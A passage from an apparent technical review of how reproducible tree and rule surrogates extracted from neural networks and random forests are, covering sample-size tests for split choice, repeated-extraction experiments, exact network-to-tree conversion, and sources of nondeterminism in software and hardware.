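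The earlier example shows this if we change it so that the output is 1 only when x₁ exceeds 0.5 and x₂ exceeds 0.52. The split on x₂ is now the unique best root, with a gain 0.0096 higher than that of the split on x₁. The theorem therefore applies, and with enough queries every run will almost certainly start with x₂. With 1,000 queries, however, the split on x₂ beats the split on x₁ in only about 81% of runs, and two runs agree on which of these splits is better about 70% of the time.

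### How many queries one split needs

*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) turns this reasoning into a test that a program can run at each node. The program estimates the risk that a new query sample would lead to a different split, and requests more queries if that risk is too high.

Take two candidate splits whose true gains differ by d. The program sees only an estimate d̂, calculated from the proportions of sampled inputs that fall in each branch with each class. In a large sample such proportions are approximately normally distributed, by the central limit theorem. The gain is a smooth function of them and is therefore almost linear over the small range in which they vary. The estimated difference is then approximately normal too:

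d̂ ~ Normal(d, s²/n)

Here s is the per-sample standard deviation, which measures how much the contribution of a single query to the difference varies.

Now suppose a second run draws its own n inputs and obtains d̂*. Both estimates have the same mean and the same variance, and they are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum of the two:

d̂* − d̂ ~ Normal(0, 2s²/n)

An analyst who has seen only d̂ can use this to predict d̂*. The prediction centres on d̂ and has variance 2s²/n, twice the variance of one estimate, because both the old and the new sample contain error. The second run reverses the choice if d̂* has the opposite sign. To keep the risk of that below α, the observed difference must satisfy

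d̂ > z × √(2s²/n)

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Solving for n gives the required sample size, with d̂ standing in for the unknown d:

n ≈ 2z²s² / d²

For a 10% risk, z is 1.28. If s is 0.5, detecting a difference in gain of 0.01 requires about 8,200 queries, and a difference of 0.001 requires about 820,000. A difference ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many queries. In the example with the moved edge, s is about 0.34, so about 4,100 queries are needed. If the edge were at 0.502 instead of 0.52, about 410,000 would be needed.

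These numbers are for one split in one tree. TREPAN used at least 1,000 instances per split, which by the same formula is enough only to distinguish splits whose gains differ by about 0.03 or more. A user could not tell from the fidelity score that a sample was too small, because two splits whose gains differ by 0.001 separate the network's labels almost equally well, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers fidelity. In the journal version of their paper, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2024) indeed found that fidelity did not change with the cap on queries.

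The program doesn't know d in advance, so it works in stages. It draws an initial sample and calculates p, the estimated probability that a new sample would reverse the choice. If p is too high, it increases the sample to

n′ = n × (z_α / z_p)²

where z_α and z_p are the normal values for the tolerated risk and the current one. For example, if 1,000 queries leave a 30% risk, the target of 10% calls for about 6,000. The new estimate of d may be smaller than the old one, so the program may have to repeat this step several times.

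If the true difference is d and n follows the formula exactly, each run picks the better split about 96.5% of the time, and two runs agree about 93% of the time. A real test can do worse, because it stops when the *observed* difference is large enough, and a small true difference can look large by chance.

### Many candidates at one node

A node usually has hundreds of possible splits, and any of them might score best in a new sample. Zhou and colleagues compare the current best split with each alternative, then add up the probabilities that the alternative would score higher in a new sample. The sum is an upper limit on the probability that at least one alternative would do so, whatever the correlations between them. This is analogous to the Bonferroni correction. The limit is cautious because a sample in which several alternatives score higher is counted several times.

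The number of rivals affects the required sample less than how close they are to the best split. Suppose 100 rivals all trail the best split by 0.01. Each can then contribute at most 0.1% risk, which raises z from 1.28 to 3.09 and the sample from 8,200 to about 48,000. Having 100 rivals instead of one therefore requires about six times as many queries, whereas a single rival ten times closer requires 100 times as many. Most candidates are far behind the best, and the program drops them after a few rounds.

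Zhou and colleagues also restrict the thresholds to the midpoints between neighbouring values in the original training data. The candidates are then the same in every run, so two runs can produce exactly the same threshold, which is practically impossible when thresholds come from the query sample. But the restriction also creates near-ties, because neighbouring thresholds on one feature make almost the same split.

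Suppose the gain, plotted against the threshold, has a smooth peak, and a rival threshold lies close to the best one. Halving the distance between them cuts d to a quarter but only halves s², because the two splits differ only in how they treat inputs between the thresholds. By the formula, the required sample then becomes eight times as large.

Lu and Lee reach a more optimistic result. They prove that when the best split is unique, the error in the estimated threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries, so doubling the queries halves the error. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1, their approximation puts the threshold within 0.01 of the best value, with 95% confidence, after 150 queries. But their proof replaces the explained model with its average over all the other features. An ordinary query sample does not provide that average, because the other features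 vary between inputs and add noise to the labels. The 1/n rate is therefore best read as a favourable case. It also applies only to the threshold, not to the choice of feature.

When two splits are too close to separate, the test could need more queries indefinitely. Zhou and colleagues stop it at a fixed cap and accept whichever split is ahead. A cap is unavoidable, but it means the guarantee does not hold at exactly the nodes where runs are most likely to differ. Users would need to know which nodes hit the cap.

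### From one split to a whole surrogate

Errors near the top of a tree spread downwards. If a run picks the right feature but a slightly wrong threshold, some inputs go down the wrong branch. Bastani and colleagues show that the resulting mismatch at a child node is at most the mismatch at its parent plus a term proportional to the error in the parent's threshold. These errors add up with depth, but each shrinks as n grows. Picking the wrong feature has a larger effect because, as in TREPAN, it changes the population at every node below, so there is no reason to expect the later splits to match.

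A small risk of disagreement at each split therefore becomes a large risk for the whole tree. A complete tree with four levels of questions has 15 splits. If two runs agree on each split with probability 93%, given that they agree on everything above it, they produce the same tree only about a third of the time. Reducing the risk for the whole tree to 10% means reducing the risk per split to about 0.7%, which takes about 31,000 queries per split when d is 0.01 and s is 0.5.

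Lu and Lee address this problem by repeating the choice at each node, typically 100 times with new samples, and using the most common split. A split chosen over a single rival in 60% of single attempts would be selected by this procedure about 97% of the time, which stops most errors before they spread. The procedure uses 100 times as many queries, and an exact tie would still be decided at random.

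These tests all depend on building a tree one split at a time. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) applies the same sample-size formula to complete surrogates, so it also works for rule lists and mathematical formulas. Zhou, Xu and Hooker first generate many candidate surrogates and group them by structure. Two trees belong to the same group if they test the same feature at every node, even if their thresholds differ. The researchers then compare the best member of each group by average loss, which measures how badly a surrogate's outputs match the explained model's. In the formula, d becomes the difference in average loss between two surrogates, and s becomes the standard deviation of the difference in their losses on a single query.

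Grouping candidates by structure means the test no longer has to choose between neighbouring thresholds, but complexity is still a problem. With ten features, there are 10⁷ ways to assign features to the seven nodes of a complete three-level tree, and 10¹⁵ ways for a four-level tree. Zhou, Xu and Hooker assume that the gap between the closest candidates shrinks as surrogates become more complex, and prove that the guaranteed chance of the test stopping at a given sample size then falls. They therefore limit the size of the surrogates. The method also compares only the structures its search has generated, so it cannot select a good one that the search missed.

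Another limit is that the formula is undefined for trees A and B. They test different features at the root, so they belong to different groups, but their outputs are identical on every input. Both d and s are therefore zero, which gives 0 ÷ 0. Zhou, Xu and Hooker merge equivalent mathematical formulas, such as x + y and y + x, before comparing them. They do not merge equivalent trees, although Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's path-by-path check could identify such pairs quickly.

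### When more queries cannot help

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places this difficulty in a general theory of explanation. Its central proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, a surrogate model inferred from a finite set of observations of the network. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that standard analyses linked to social emotions.

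An explanation task then has three parts: a distribution μ of queries, a class E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of the error in an explanation's answers. The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = average over queries q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk, ignoring differences that the researcher declared unimportant in advance. For a tree surrogate, the queries can be inputs from the sampling distribution, and E can be the set of trees up to a given size. If D is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, the risk is one minus the fidelity. Trees A and B both have zero risk, so the task is not identifiable unless the researcher declared the order of questions unimportant in advance.

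Repeated runs can disagree because of estimation error or non-identifiability. Estimation error occurs because the risks are estimated from a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Non-identifiability occurs when several explanations share the lowest risk, and it would remain even if every risk were known exactly. The sample-size formula addresses only estimation error.

Increasing the query sample can help distinguish the two causes. Suppose one of two competing root splits wins 60% of runs with 1,000 queries each. If that split is truly better, the normal approximation predicts that it will win about 79% of runs with 10,000 queries and 99% with 100,000. If the splits are exactly tied, each will win about 50% of runs at every sample size. A very small difference would also keep the shares near 50% over this range, so the experiment can put an upper limit on the difference but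 can't prove that it is zero.

When more queries of the same kind cannot single out one explanation, a different kind of query may. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a system copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation here is a set of units that suffices to reproduce the behaviour when the rest are fixed at 0. A alone, B alone, and the two together all suffice, and all three explanations have zero risk however many ordinary inputs are tested. A preference for small explanations excludes the pair, but A and B are interchangeable, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

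If the experimenter sets unit A to 1 directly, the system outputs 1 even when X is 0. The explanation that contains only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that contains only A, so only the explanation with both units remains. If some explanation answers every query correctly, adding new kinds of query can shrink the set of perfect explanations but cannot enlarge it.

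For surrogates, the remedy depends on why the candidates fit equally well. If two yes/no features always coincide in the data, inputs in which they differ can distinguish them, though such inputs may never occur in use. Trees A and B are a harder case because no query about outputs can separate them. Imposing an order, such as always preferring the feature that comes first in the alphabet, would give the task a unique answer, but the resulting order of questions would contain no information about the network.

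Many models with nearly the same accuracy use different features, a phenomenon known as the Rashomon effect. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) argue that this is welcome in predictive models because it lets a developer pick one that is also simple or fair. Their argument works when the chosen model will make the decisions. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction for surrogates. A tree that replaces the network reasonably explains its own predictions even if chance shaped it, but they require a tree to be reproducible if it is supposed to reveal something about the network.

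When a task is not identifiable, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations instead of an arbitrary member. This is easy for trees A and B, because the statement "the output is 1 only when both features exceed 0.5" describes both. It is harder when the surrogates compute different functions. In the example with one permitted question, the report would have to give both "x₁ > 0.4" and "x₂ > 0.4", and say that each matches the network on 76% of inputs.

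## Experiments that extract trees and rules repeatedly from one model

Theory predicts that larger query samples make repeated extractions more similar, except where candidate splits are tied or nearly tied. The most detailed experiments on this question extract many surrogates from one fixed random forest. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. These experiments test the extraction procedures well but do not show how the procedures behave on neural networks. Two papers from late 2026 repeat extractions from neural networks on a smaller scale.

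### More queries bring trees closer together

Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether a patient had a high risk of type 2 diabetes, using 384 features that covered diagnosis codes, prescriptions and demographics. From this forest they extracted ten trees with their own algorithm and ten with Breiman and Shang's older "born-again" algorithm. They compared trees from the same algorithm by position match, the share of corresponding nodes with identical splits.

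With 2,000 samples, the average share was 0.52 for Bastani and colleagues' algorithm and 0.22 for the older born-again algorithm. With 20,000 samples, it was 0.67 and 0.25. They attribute the gap to sampling, because the born-again algorithm discards inputs that don't reach a node and so has few left for its lower splits. The averages come from a single forest and the paper gives no margin of error, but the gap is large.

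The result supports the prediction about sample size, but agreement can grow slowly. Even with 20,000 samples per node, two trees differed at a third of their positions. Most of those differences are probably not small shifts in a threshold, because a diagnosis code is either present or absent and so allows only one threshold.

For the rest of their work on diabetes, Bastani and colleagues extracted trees with only 1,000 samples per node. They picked one tree at random and tested how well graduate students understood it. If agreement at 1,000 samples was no higher than at 2,000, another randomly picked tree would have differed from that tree at about half or more of its positions.

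Zhou and colleagues applied a stricter standard by counting how often the whole tree structure recurred. They began with simulated data that suited a tree almost perfectly. Each case had five features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the probability of class 1 depended mostly on simple tests, such as whether x₁ exceeded 0.5 and x₂ exceeded 0.7. They trained a forest on 1,000 cases, froze it, and extracted 100 five-layer trees at each of three query limits (10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 per node). Every extraction used their split test with a tolerated risk of 10%.

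All 100 trees had the same structure only at the highest cap. Fidelity was about 95% at every setting. The identical trees are strong evidence that extraction is reproducible at the highest cap, but they do not rule out exceptions. If 3% of extractions gave a different structure, 100 trees would still all match about one time in twenty.

Some nodes needed close to a million queries, about a thousand times the minimum that TREPAN used, even though the data had only five features and followed a handful of tests.

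For a practical task, Zhou and colleagues then trained a forest on 836 people's clinical diagnoses and their answers to an 88-question screening tool for severe depression. From the forest they extracted a tree that uses at most five questions per patient and gives the same result as the forest about 90% of the time. With up to 500,000 queries per split, the most common structure appeared in 86 of 100 runs, so two analysts who each ran the extraction once would get the same structure about three-quarters of the time.

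Zhou and colleagues suspect that many of the possible splits were almost equally good, so the test kept reaching its cap without finding one that was clearly best. Such near-ties would explain the 14 other runs, as theory predicts. This matters because a different seed could produce a screening tool with different questions for patients.

### What changes between runs

Zhou, Xu and Hooker printed the most common structures from their experiments, so readers can check whether trees that aren't identical differ in one node near the bottom or throughout. A count of identical structures does not show this. They trained one forest on 961 mammography cases and another on 569 breast-tissue samples, then extracted surrogates from each forest 100 times, with new synthetic inputs each time. The surrogates were trees with three levels of questions, lists of up to three rules, and short mathematical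 formulas. They ignored differences in thresholds and coefficients when comparing structures.

They also compared two versions of the procedure. The plain version used 1,000 inputs to choose the best of many candidate surrogates. The stabilised version applied their sample-size test, which could raise the number of inputs to 100,000. The table shows the share of runs that returned the most common structure.

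| Explained forest | Surrogate | Plain version | Stabilised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammography | Rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammography | Formula | 66% | 83% |
| Breast tissue | Tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast tissue | Rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast tissue | Formula | 48% | 95% |

Stabilisation helped in all six cases. Without it, results were worst for the breast-tissue trees, where the most common structure appeared in only 11 runs. Based on the reported shares, two runs had a 2% to 4% chance of returning the same structure.

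The likely reason is that several features measure nearly the same thing. The trees mostly split on the radius, perimeter and area of the most extreme cell nuclei, and a nucleus with a large radius also has a large perimeter and area. Splits on these features are therefore almost equally good. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker applied the earlier split test to the same data, with the same limit on depth, it did not produce a stable structure, although it had succeeded on the simulated data.

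On the mammography data, the plain trees varied less than one might infer from the 44%. The most common tree splits first on whether the mass has an irregular shape, and then on whether its margin is circumscribed (sharply outlined). Another tree, which 18% of runs returned, makes these two splits in the opposite order. Both trees divide the cases into the same four groups, and both split any given group on the same third feature. Because every feature is yes/no, they end with the same eight sets of cases. They differ only in the way that trees A and B do.

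The structures with 20% and 9% of the runs form another such pair. They differ from the first pair only in the age band that one of the third questions tests. So 91 of the 100 runs agreed on the two features at the top and on three of the four questions below them. A reader could expect another run to show that the forest's output depends on shape and margin, but could not expect it to put shape before margin, because 64 of these runs put shape first and 27 put margin first.

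The stabilised version put shape first in all 100 runs. Since the two orders describe the same function, this probably reflects how the tree learner works. With enough inputs, it reliably detects that the question about shape has a slightly higher gain at the root. The higher gain reflects a small difference in the forest's behaviour, since shape alone separates the forest's labels a little better than margin alone on these synthetic inputs.

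The order of the rules is part of the explanation because these are falling rule lists. Each rule applies only if the earlier ones do not, and its estimated risk cannot exceed that of the rule above it. One list gives a 90% risk of malignancy to patients aged 60 or over whose mass has an ill-defined margin, then 82% to other masses with an irregular shape, 45% to those with a spiculated (spiky) margin, and 6% to the rest. This structure was the most common in the plain version, appearing in 21% of runs. The same structure with the first two rules swapped appeared in 19%.

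With stabilisation, the second of these lists rose to 94% and the first fell to 1%. The most frequent result from small samples was therefore not the most frequent result from larger ones. A gap of two runs in a hundred is too small to show which result is more likely, so anyone who extracts several surrogates and reports the most common one should also report how close the second most common came.

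Lu and Lee repeat the choice of split at each node and record how often each feature is chosen and how widely its threshold varies, so a user can see which splits are stable. To save computation, they suggest a hybrid tree that repeats the choice only for the nodes people will read, with large subtrees grown below them by an ordinary algorithm to raise fidelity. The readable part should then recur from run to run, while the rest of the tree may still change.

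Larger query samples do not remove every source of variation. Bénard and colleagues ran two rule learners, RuleFit and Node harvest, several times on the same manufacturing data. Both take their rules from randomly grown trees, and both produced quite different lists between runs. SIRUS returned the same six rules each time and predicted as well as a random forest. These rules are learned directly from data and are not surrogates, but extraction procedures that use a random search, such as G-REX, also produce rules that vary between runs.

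### Repeated extraction from neural networks

Bastani and colleagues also extracted trees from five neural networks to measure fidelity, but they tested stability only on the diabetes forest.

Tree surrogates may be less reproducible for networks than for forests. Each tree in a forest splits on one feature at a time, so the forest's output jumps at thresholds, and a surrogate tree can place its splits at the largest jumps. A network's output usually changes more gradually, and the boundary between its classes can run diagonally across several features. A tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with steps, and many different sets of steps may fit about equally well. This would make near-ties more common, but experiments on forests cannot test it.

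*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) repeated an extraction on a vision transformer, a neural network that cuts an image into small patches and processes them together. The transformer sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each category, AtomEx builds a separate surrogate that imitates the network's yes-or-no decision.

The procedure first learns up to ten groups of image regions that recur across photographs, such as wheels or rows of windows. It does this by training an intermediate model to match the network's decisions using only the groups' locations. It then replaces the intermediate model with a scorecard. Each group that favours the category adds points if it covers enough of the image, and the surrogate assigns the image to the category if the total is high enough. On one school-bus scorecard, which required 5 points, a bus scored 14 and an ambulance scored 2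 for its wheels.

Tredowicz and colleagues ran the procedure with three seeds and compared the groups for beagles and school buses. A new seed changes random steps in the search, such as which groups are temporarily switched off during training, but not the network. The intermediate models all imitated the network well, with fidelity of 99.4%, 99.5% and 98.8% for beagles, and 99.8%, 99.7% and 97.2% for school buses. These figures give equal weight to the images the network accepts and the images it rejects.

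Tredowicz and colleagues matched groups from one seed with groups from another by the pixels they shared. The matched groups had Jaccard scores between 0.33 and 0.85. As a baseline, they took the second seed's groups from a different photograph of the same category, and the score was about 0.05. In each pair of seeds, up to two of the groups that favoured the category had no counterpart.

The explanations varied less between seeds for school buses than for beagles. For school buses, all three seeds gave nearly the same groups: the roof, the rows of windows, the lower body and the wheels. The total area that counted in favour of the category had an overlap of 0.75 between seeds. For beagles, the overlap was 0.55, and the dog was divided differently with each seed. One seed gave a group for the muzzle and face, worth 2 points on its scorecard, while another gave no matching group. The third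 seed, which had the lowest fidelity, gave a group that also included specks of grass.

Tredowicz and colleagues also compared the groups with body parts that people had outlined, and the results show the same contrast. They scored the agreement with normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1. Across the three seeds, the score ranged from 0.086 to 0.167 for beagles, but only from 0.088 to 0.109 for school buses. Someone who judged the method from one beagle run could therefore have got about twice the score of another run.

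Tredowicz and colleagues chose their main measures before they looked at the results and gave a baseline for each, which makes the comparison credible. With only three seeds, however, it can show that groups sometimes fail to recur, but not how often. It also covers only the groups, and two scorecards with the same groups could still differ in their points or thresholds.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, repeated a different kind of extraction, in which an AI agent writes the explanation. The agent explained small language models from a public suite called Pando, whose developers had trained each model to follow a hidden rule when recommending whether to buy a car. Researchers can therefore check an explanation against the planted rule, which is not possible for the diabetes forest or the vision transformer.

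The agent is a large language model. It receives ten of the network's decisions, with scores that estimate how much each item in the car's description affected each decision, and writes a rule in plain English. A second language model applies this rule to 90 other cars. The rule's fidelity, which Wang and colleagues call rule-recovery accuracy, is the share of the network's decisions on those cars that the second model predicts correctly.

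They ran the same agent five times on each of two networks. The first network's rule was to recommend any car from 2010 or earlier. All five runs found this rule and predicted every decision correctly, and only the wording differed. The second network's rule was a three-level tree that used fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The five runs gave these rules for recommending a car:

| Run | Extracted rule | Accuracy |
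|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloth interior and price up to $80,000, or leather and $25,000 to $55,000 | 0.76 |
| 2 | Cloth interior and price below $80,000, or leather, below $60,000 and under 30 miles per gallon | 0.87 |
| 3 | An odd number of these hold: cloth interior, used condition, front-wheel drive | 0.47 |
| 4 | 18 to 27 or 40 to 45 miles per gallon | 0.57 |
| 5 | Cloth interior and price below $80,000, or leather and $25,000 to $60,000 | 0.77 |

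None of the runs recovered the planted rule or produced a rule that included horsepower. Runs 1 and 5 gave nearly the same rule, and run 2 gave a variation on it, but the rules from runs 3 and 4 had little in common with the others. The Jaccard score for the features in the rules, averaged over all ten pairs of runs, is 0.34, compared with 1 for the first network.

The second network also shows that an explanation can recur and still be wrong. Price appears in three of the five rules, but the planted rule does not use it. If every run used the same ten cars, as the design suggests, price may have correlated with the decisions by chance in that small sample, and more runs on the same cars could have repeated the error. Using new cars in each run would have tested this.

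Wang and colleagues treat the variation as noise in a comparison of interpretability tools. They run each trial five times, drop the highest and lowest accuracy, and average the other three, which gives 0.70 for the second network. This is a sensible way to rank tools, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand the network, because there is no way to average the rules themselves. A user who runs the agent once gets one row of the table and can't tell from it that other runs give different results.

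Two networks are too few to establish how reproducibility depends on the complexity of the rule, but an analysis of 80 networks provides some indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues calculated how well the best single-feature rule could predict each network's decisions. Among networks with equally deep trees, agents recovered the planted rule more accurately when a single feature predicted the decisions better, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.78 depending on the tool. The analysis measured accuracy, not agreement between runs, but runs that all come close to the planted rule must also come close to one another, so agreement should be higher for simple rules.

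### Whether several accurate explanations are an advantage

Johansson and colleagues treat variation between runs as useful. They argued in 2007 that having several accurate rule sets is an advantage, and in one experiment they extracted several trees from an ensemble of neural networks and combined them to estimate probabilities. For example, if seven of ten trees assign a case to class 1, the estimated probability of that class could be 0.7. This method works only because the extractions differ, since ten identical trees would give no more information than one.

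The argument is convincing when the rules are meant to describe the world. *The Truth is in There*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Johansson, König and Niklasson, shows how far that aim can differ from explaining a network. They applied their genetic algorithm, G-REX, to networks that used advertising spending and earlier results to predict whether a car brand would have a "good week", one in which an unusually large share of interviewees named it first. G-REX scored each candidate rule by how well it matched the networks, with a penalty for length.

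For Hyundai, the networks were right in 37 of the 50 test weeks (74%) and the extracted rule was right in 47 (94%). The two must therefore have disagreed in at least ten weeks, so the rule's fidelity to the networks was at most 80% over the test period. Several rules of this kind could all describe the car market usefully without describing the networks well.

Zhou and colleagues require a tree to be reproducible if it is supposed to reveal something about the explained model. If one extracted tree splits on shape first and the next splits on margin first, a reader who sees only one tree cannot know whether the order of its splits reflects the model or the random seed.

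This reply is sound, but it requires only that the claim a reader takes from the tree recur, not that every run produce an identical tree. In the plain mammography runs, the top two levels used shape and margin in at least 91 of 100 extractions, while shape came first in about two thirds. Extracting several rule sets, as Johansson and colleagues recommend, is a good way to find out which claims recur, provided the user sees every set.

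Recurrence is also only a minimum requirement. Most of the AtomEx groups recurred across seeds, and Tredowicz and colleagues tested whether the groups also predicted how the network would respond to edited images. When they took a group that favoured the category and replaced it with pixels from another image, the surrogate's and the network's scores moved in the same direction in 72% of cases for beagles and 77% for school buses. But when such an edit changed the network's decision, the surrogate's decision changed too in only 2% to 4% of cases.

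## What a deterministic extraction procedure establishes

Random choices caused most of the variation in these experiments, so an obvious remedy is to make extraction deterministic. A developer can do this by fixing the random seed, choosing a procedure with no random step, or converting the network exactly into an equivalent tree. Any of these can give exact repeatability, but not necessarily extraction stability.

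### Fixing the seed and removing random steps

Fixing the seed records where the random sequence starts but does not make the procedure any less random. A procedure with no random step has no seed to record. An analyst can avoid random steps by using the network's own training inputs as the query sample and fitting the surrogate with a formula. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates, which are weighted sums of the features plus a constant, to networks that output a number. A closed formula gives the weights with the lowest average squared difference from the network's outputs, and the answer is unique unless some feature is an exact combination of the others.

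Local surrogates, which explain one prediction at a time, can also avoid random draws. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, creates random variations of an input, has the model label them, and fits a simple surrogate that gives most weight to the closest variations. A variant called DLIME instead selects the inputs using hierarchical clustering, which groups similar cases by fixed rules. But DLIME may miss subtle patterns in the model, according to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026).

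### Converting a network exactly into a tree

Most extraction procedures approximate the network, and the approximation they return often depends on chance. An exact conversion avoids this by rewriting the network's weights as a tree with the same outputs. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for this called RENTT. It works for networks with piecewise-linear units, whose output follows one of several straight lines depending on the input. A ReLU unit has two pieces, "off" when its weighted sum is negative and "on" when it is positive.

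A small network shows how the conversion works. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Its output score is z = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.2, and it assigns an input to class 1 if z is above zero.

The unit h₁ is on exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 1, so that becomes the question at the root of the tree. The unit h₂ is on exactly when x₁ > x₂, which becomes the question on both branches below. Each of the four paths now fixes which units are on. Replacing every "off" unit by zero and every "on" unit by its weighted sum turns the score into one linear formula per path:

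| h₁ | h₂ | Score z |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −0.2 |
| Off | On | −x₁ + x₂ − 0.2 |
| On | Off | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.2 |
| On | On | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.2 |

For example, the input (0.9, 0.6) turns both units on. The network computes h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.3, which gives z = 0.5, and the last formula in the table gives the same result.

Deeper networks repeat the same steps. Once a path has fixed which units in one layer are on, the input to each unit in the next layer is a linear function of the original features, so whether that unit is on again depends on a weighted sum of features. RENTT computes these functions by multiplying the layers' weight matrices, with the entries for "off" units set to zero. If the network ends with a curved function such as the sigmoid, RENTT applies it to the result at the leaf.

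Every hidden unit adds a level to the tree, so a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ leaves. That is 4,096 for 12 units and about 8 × 10²⁸ for 96. RENTT keeps the tree smaller by running a dataset through the network, recording which on-off patterns occur, and building only the branches for those patterns. Monke and colleagues report these sizes for some of their trees:

| Task | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
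|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one feature | 12 | 39 |
| Weighted sum of three features | 12 | 48 |
| California house prices | 12 | 159 |
| Acceptability of cars | 12 | 398 |
| Type of forest cover | 96 | 7,638,684 |

The trees matched the networks' performance in every case, but they are hard to read. A single question can involve every feature, and the forest-cover tree has about 13 nodes for each of the 581,012 examples in the dataset. Even the tree for the absolute value of one feature has 39 nodes, although one question ("is x positive?") would be enough. The conversion preserves how the trained network happens to compute the function, including unnecessary units.

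RENTT is fast on small datasets. Monke and colleagues project that it would convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, whereas an earlier exact algorithm would take around 10⁴⁹ years. RENTT would still need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. These projections come from datasets of at most 1,728 cases, and a tree cannot have more occupied regions than its dataset has cases. The forest-cover tree suggests that converting a network with a large dataset would take much more time and memory.

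The conversion is not exact for hidden units with a curved response, such as the sigmoid. These units first need a piecewise-linear approximation, and a closer approximation makes the tree grow exponentially. The tree also lacks a branch for any on-off pattern that did not occur in the dataset. A user can add the branch later, but only with access to the original network. Two people who convert the same network with different datasets can therefore get different trees, even though the conversion has no random step.

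The order of the levels is also arbitrary, because it follows the order of the units in the network's file. If someone swaps h₁ and h₂ in the example, the root of the tree tests whether x₁ > x₂ instead. RENTT is deterministic, but the structure of its trees is therefore not implementation-invariant.

Because the trees are too complex to understand directly, Monke and colleagues summarise them with feature importance scores. For a single input, the scores come from the formula at its leaf, and swapping units does not affect them. The global scores average over the regions and count each region equally, so networks that compute the same function can have different global scores. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x and has two regions, with slopes of −1 and 1, so the average effect of x is 0. Adding a third unit, ReLU(x − 0.5), with an output weight of zero leaves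 the function unchanged but splits the region above zero in two, and the average effect becomes (−1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1/3.

### Variation hidden in software and hardware

An analyst may believe that a procedure has no random step when the software contains one. Many analysts fit decision trees with the Python library scikit-learn. According to its documentation, the tree learner shuffles the features at every split, even when it considers all of them, and selects at random among equally good splits. Fitting is deterministic only if the user sets the seed to an integer, which is not the default.

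Guillaume Lemaître (2018), a scikit-learn developer, explained on the project's mailing list that the learner keeps the first of the tied features it encounters, and the shuffle determines which one comes first. Someone who repeatedly fits a tree to the same saved file of inputs and network labels could therefore get different trees on different runs, even though the network, inputs and labels haven't changed.

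Araucana, a package that explains models with decision trees, fixes its tree learner's internal seed at 1, according to the changelog reproduced by Safety CLI. Users can still set a separate seed for other random steps, such as generating extra cases. The fixed seed makes results easier to repeat, but a stability test that tries 100 values of the separate seed would vary only the generated cases and never the choice between tied splits, so it would miss part of the variation.

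Fixing the seed also does not prevent differences caused by changes in how the data are represented. In the mailing-list thread *Decision tree results sometimes different with scaled data* (2019), a scikit-learn user compared trees fitted to the same data before and after rescaling and found that some predictions differed even with the same seed. One reply attributed this to ties. Another pointed out that the learner places each threshold midway between two neighbouring values, and that this midpoint can move when the scale changes. For instance, the midpoint between 10 and 1,000 is 505. In base-10 logarithms, the values are 1 and 3, and their midpoint of 2 corresponds to 100 on the original scale. A case with a value of 200 then falls on the other side of the split.

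The arithmetic inside the network is another source of variation. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Suppose 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are contributions to a network's score, and the network assigns an input to class 1 if the score exceeds 0.6. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives class 1, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives class 0. Only inputs almost exactly on the threshold can change class this way, but one changed label can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied splits. Even RENTT's trees match their networks only to within this kind of rounding error, because a tree does the same calculation as its network in a different order.

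Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) investigates why the order of addition varies in practice. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many cores. If each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which cores finish first. The operations that produce a language model's output don't usually add this way, so this is not usually why language models give varying answers, although many people assume it is. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave identical results.

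The main cause was batching. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides each sum. Each user's result therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, which the user cannot see or control. A model on a private computer can show the same effect if a program sends it one query at a time in one run and thousands at once in another.

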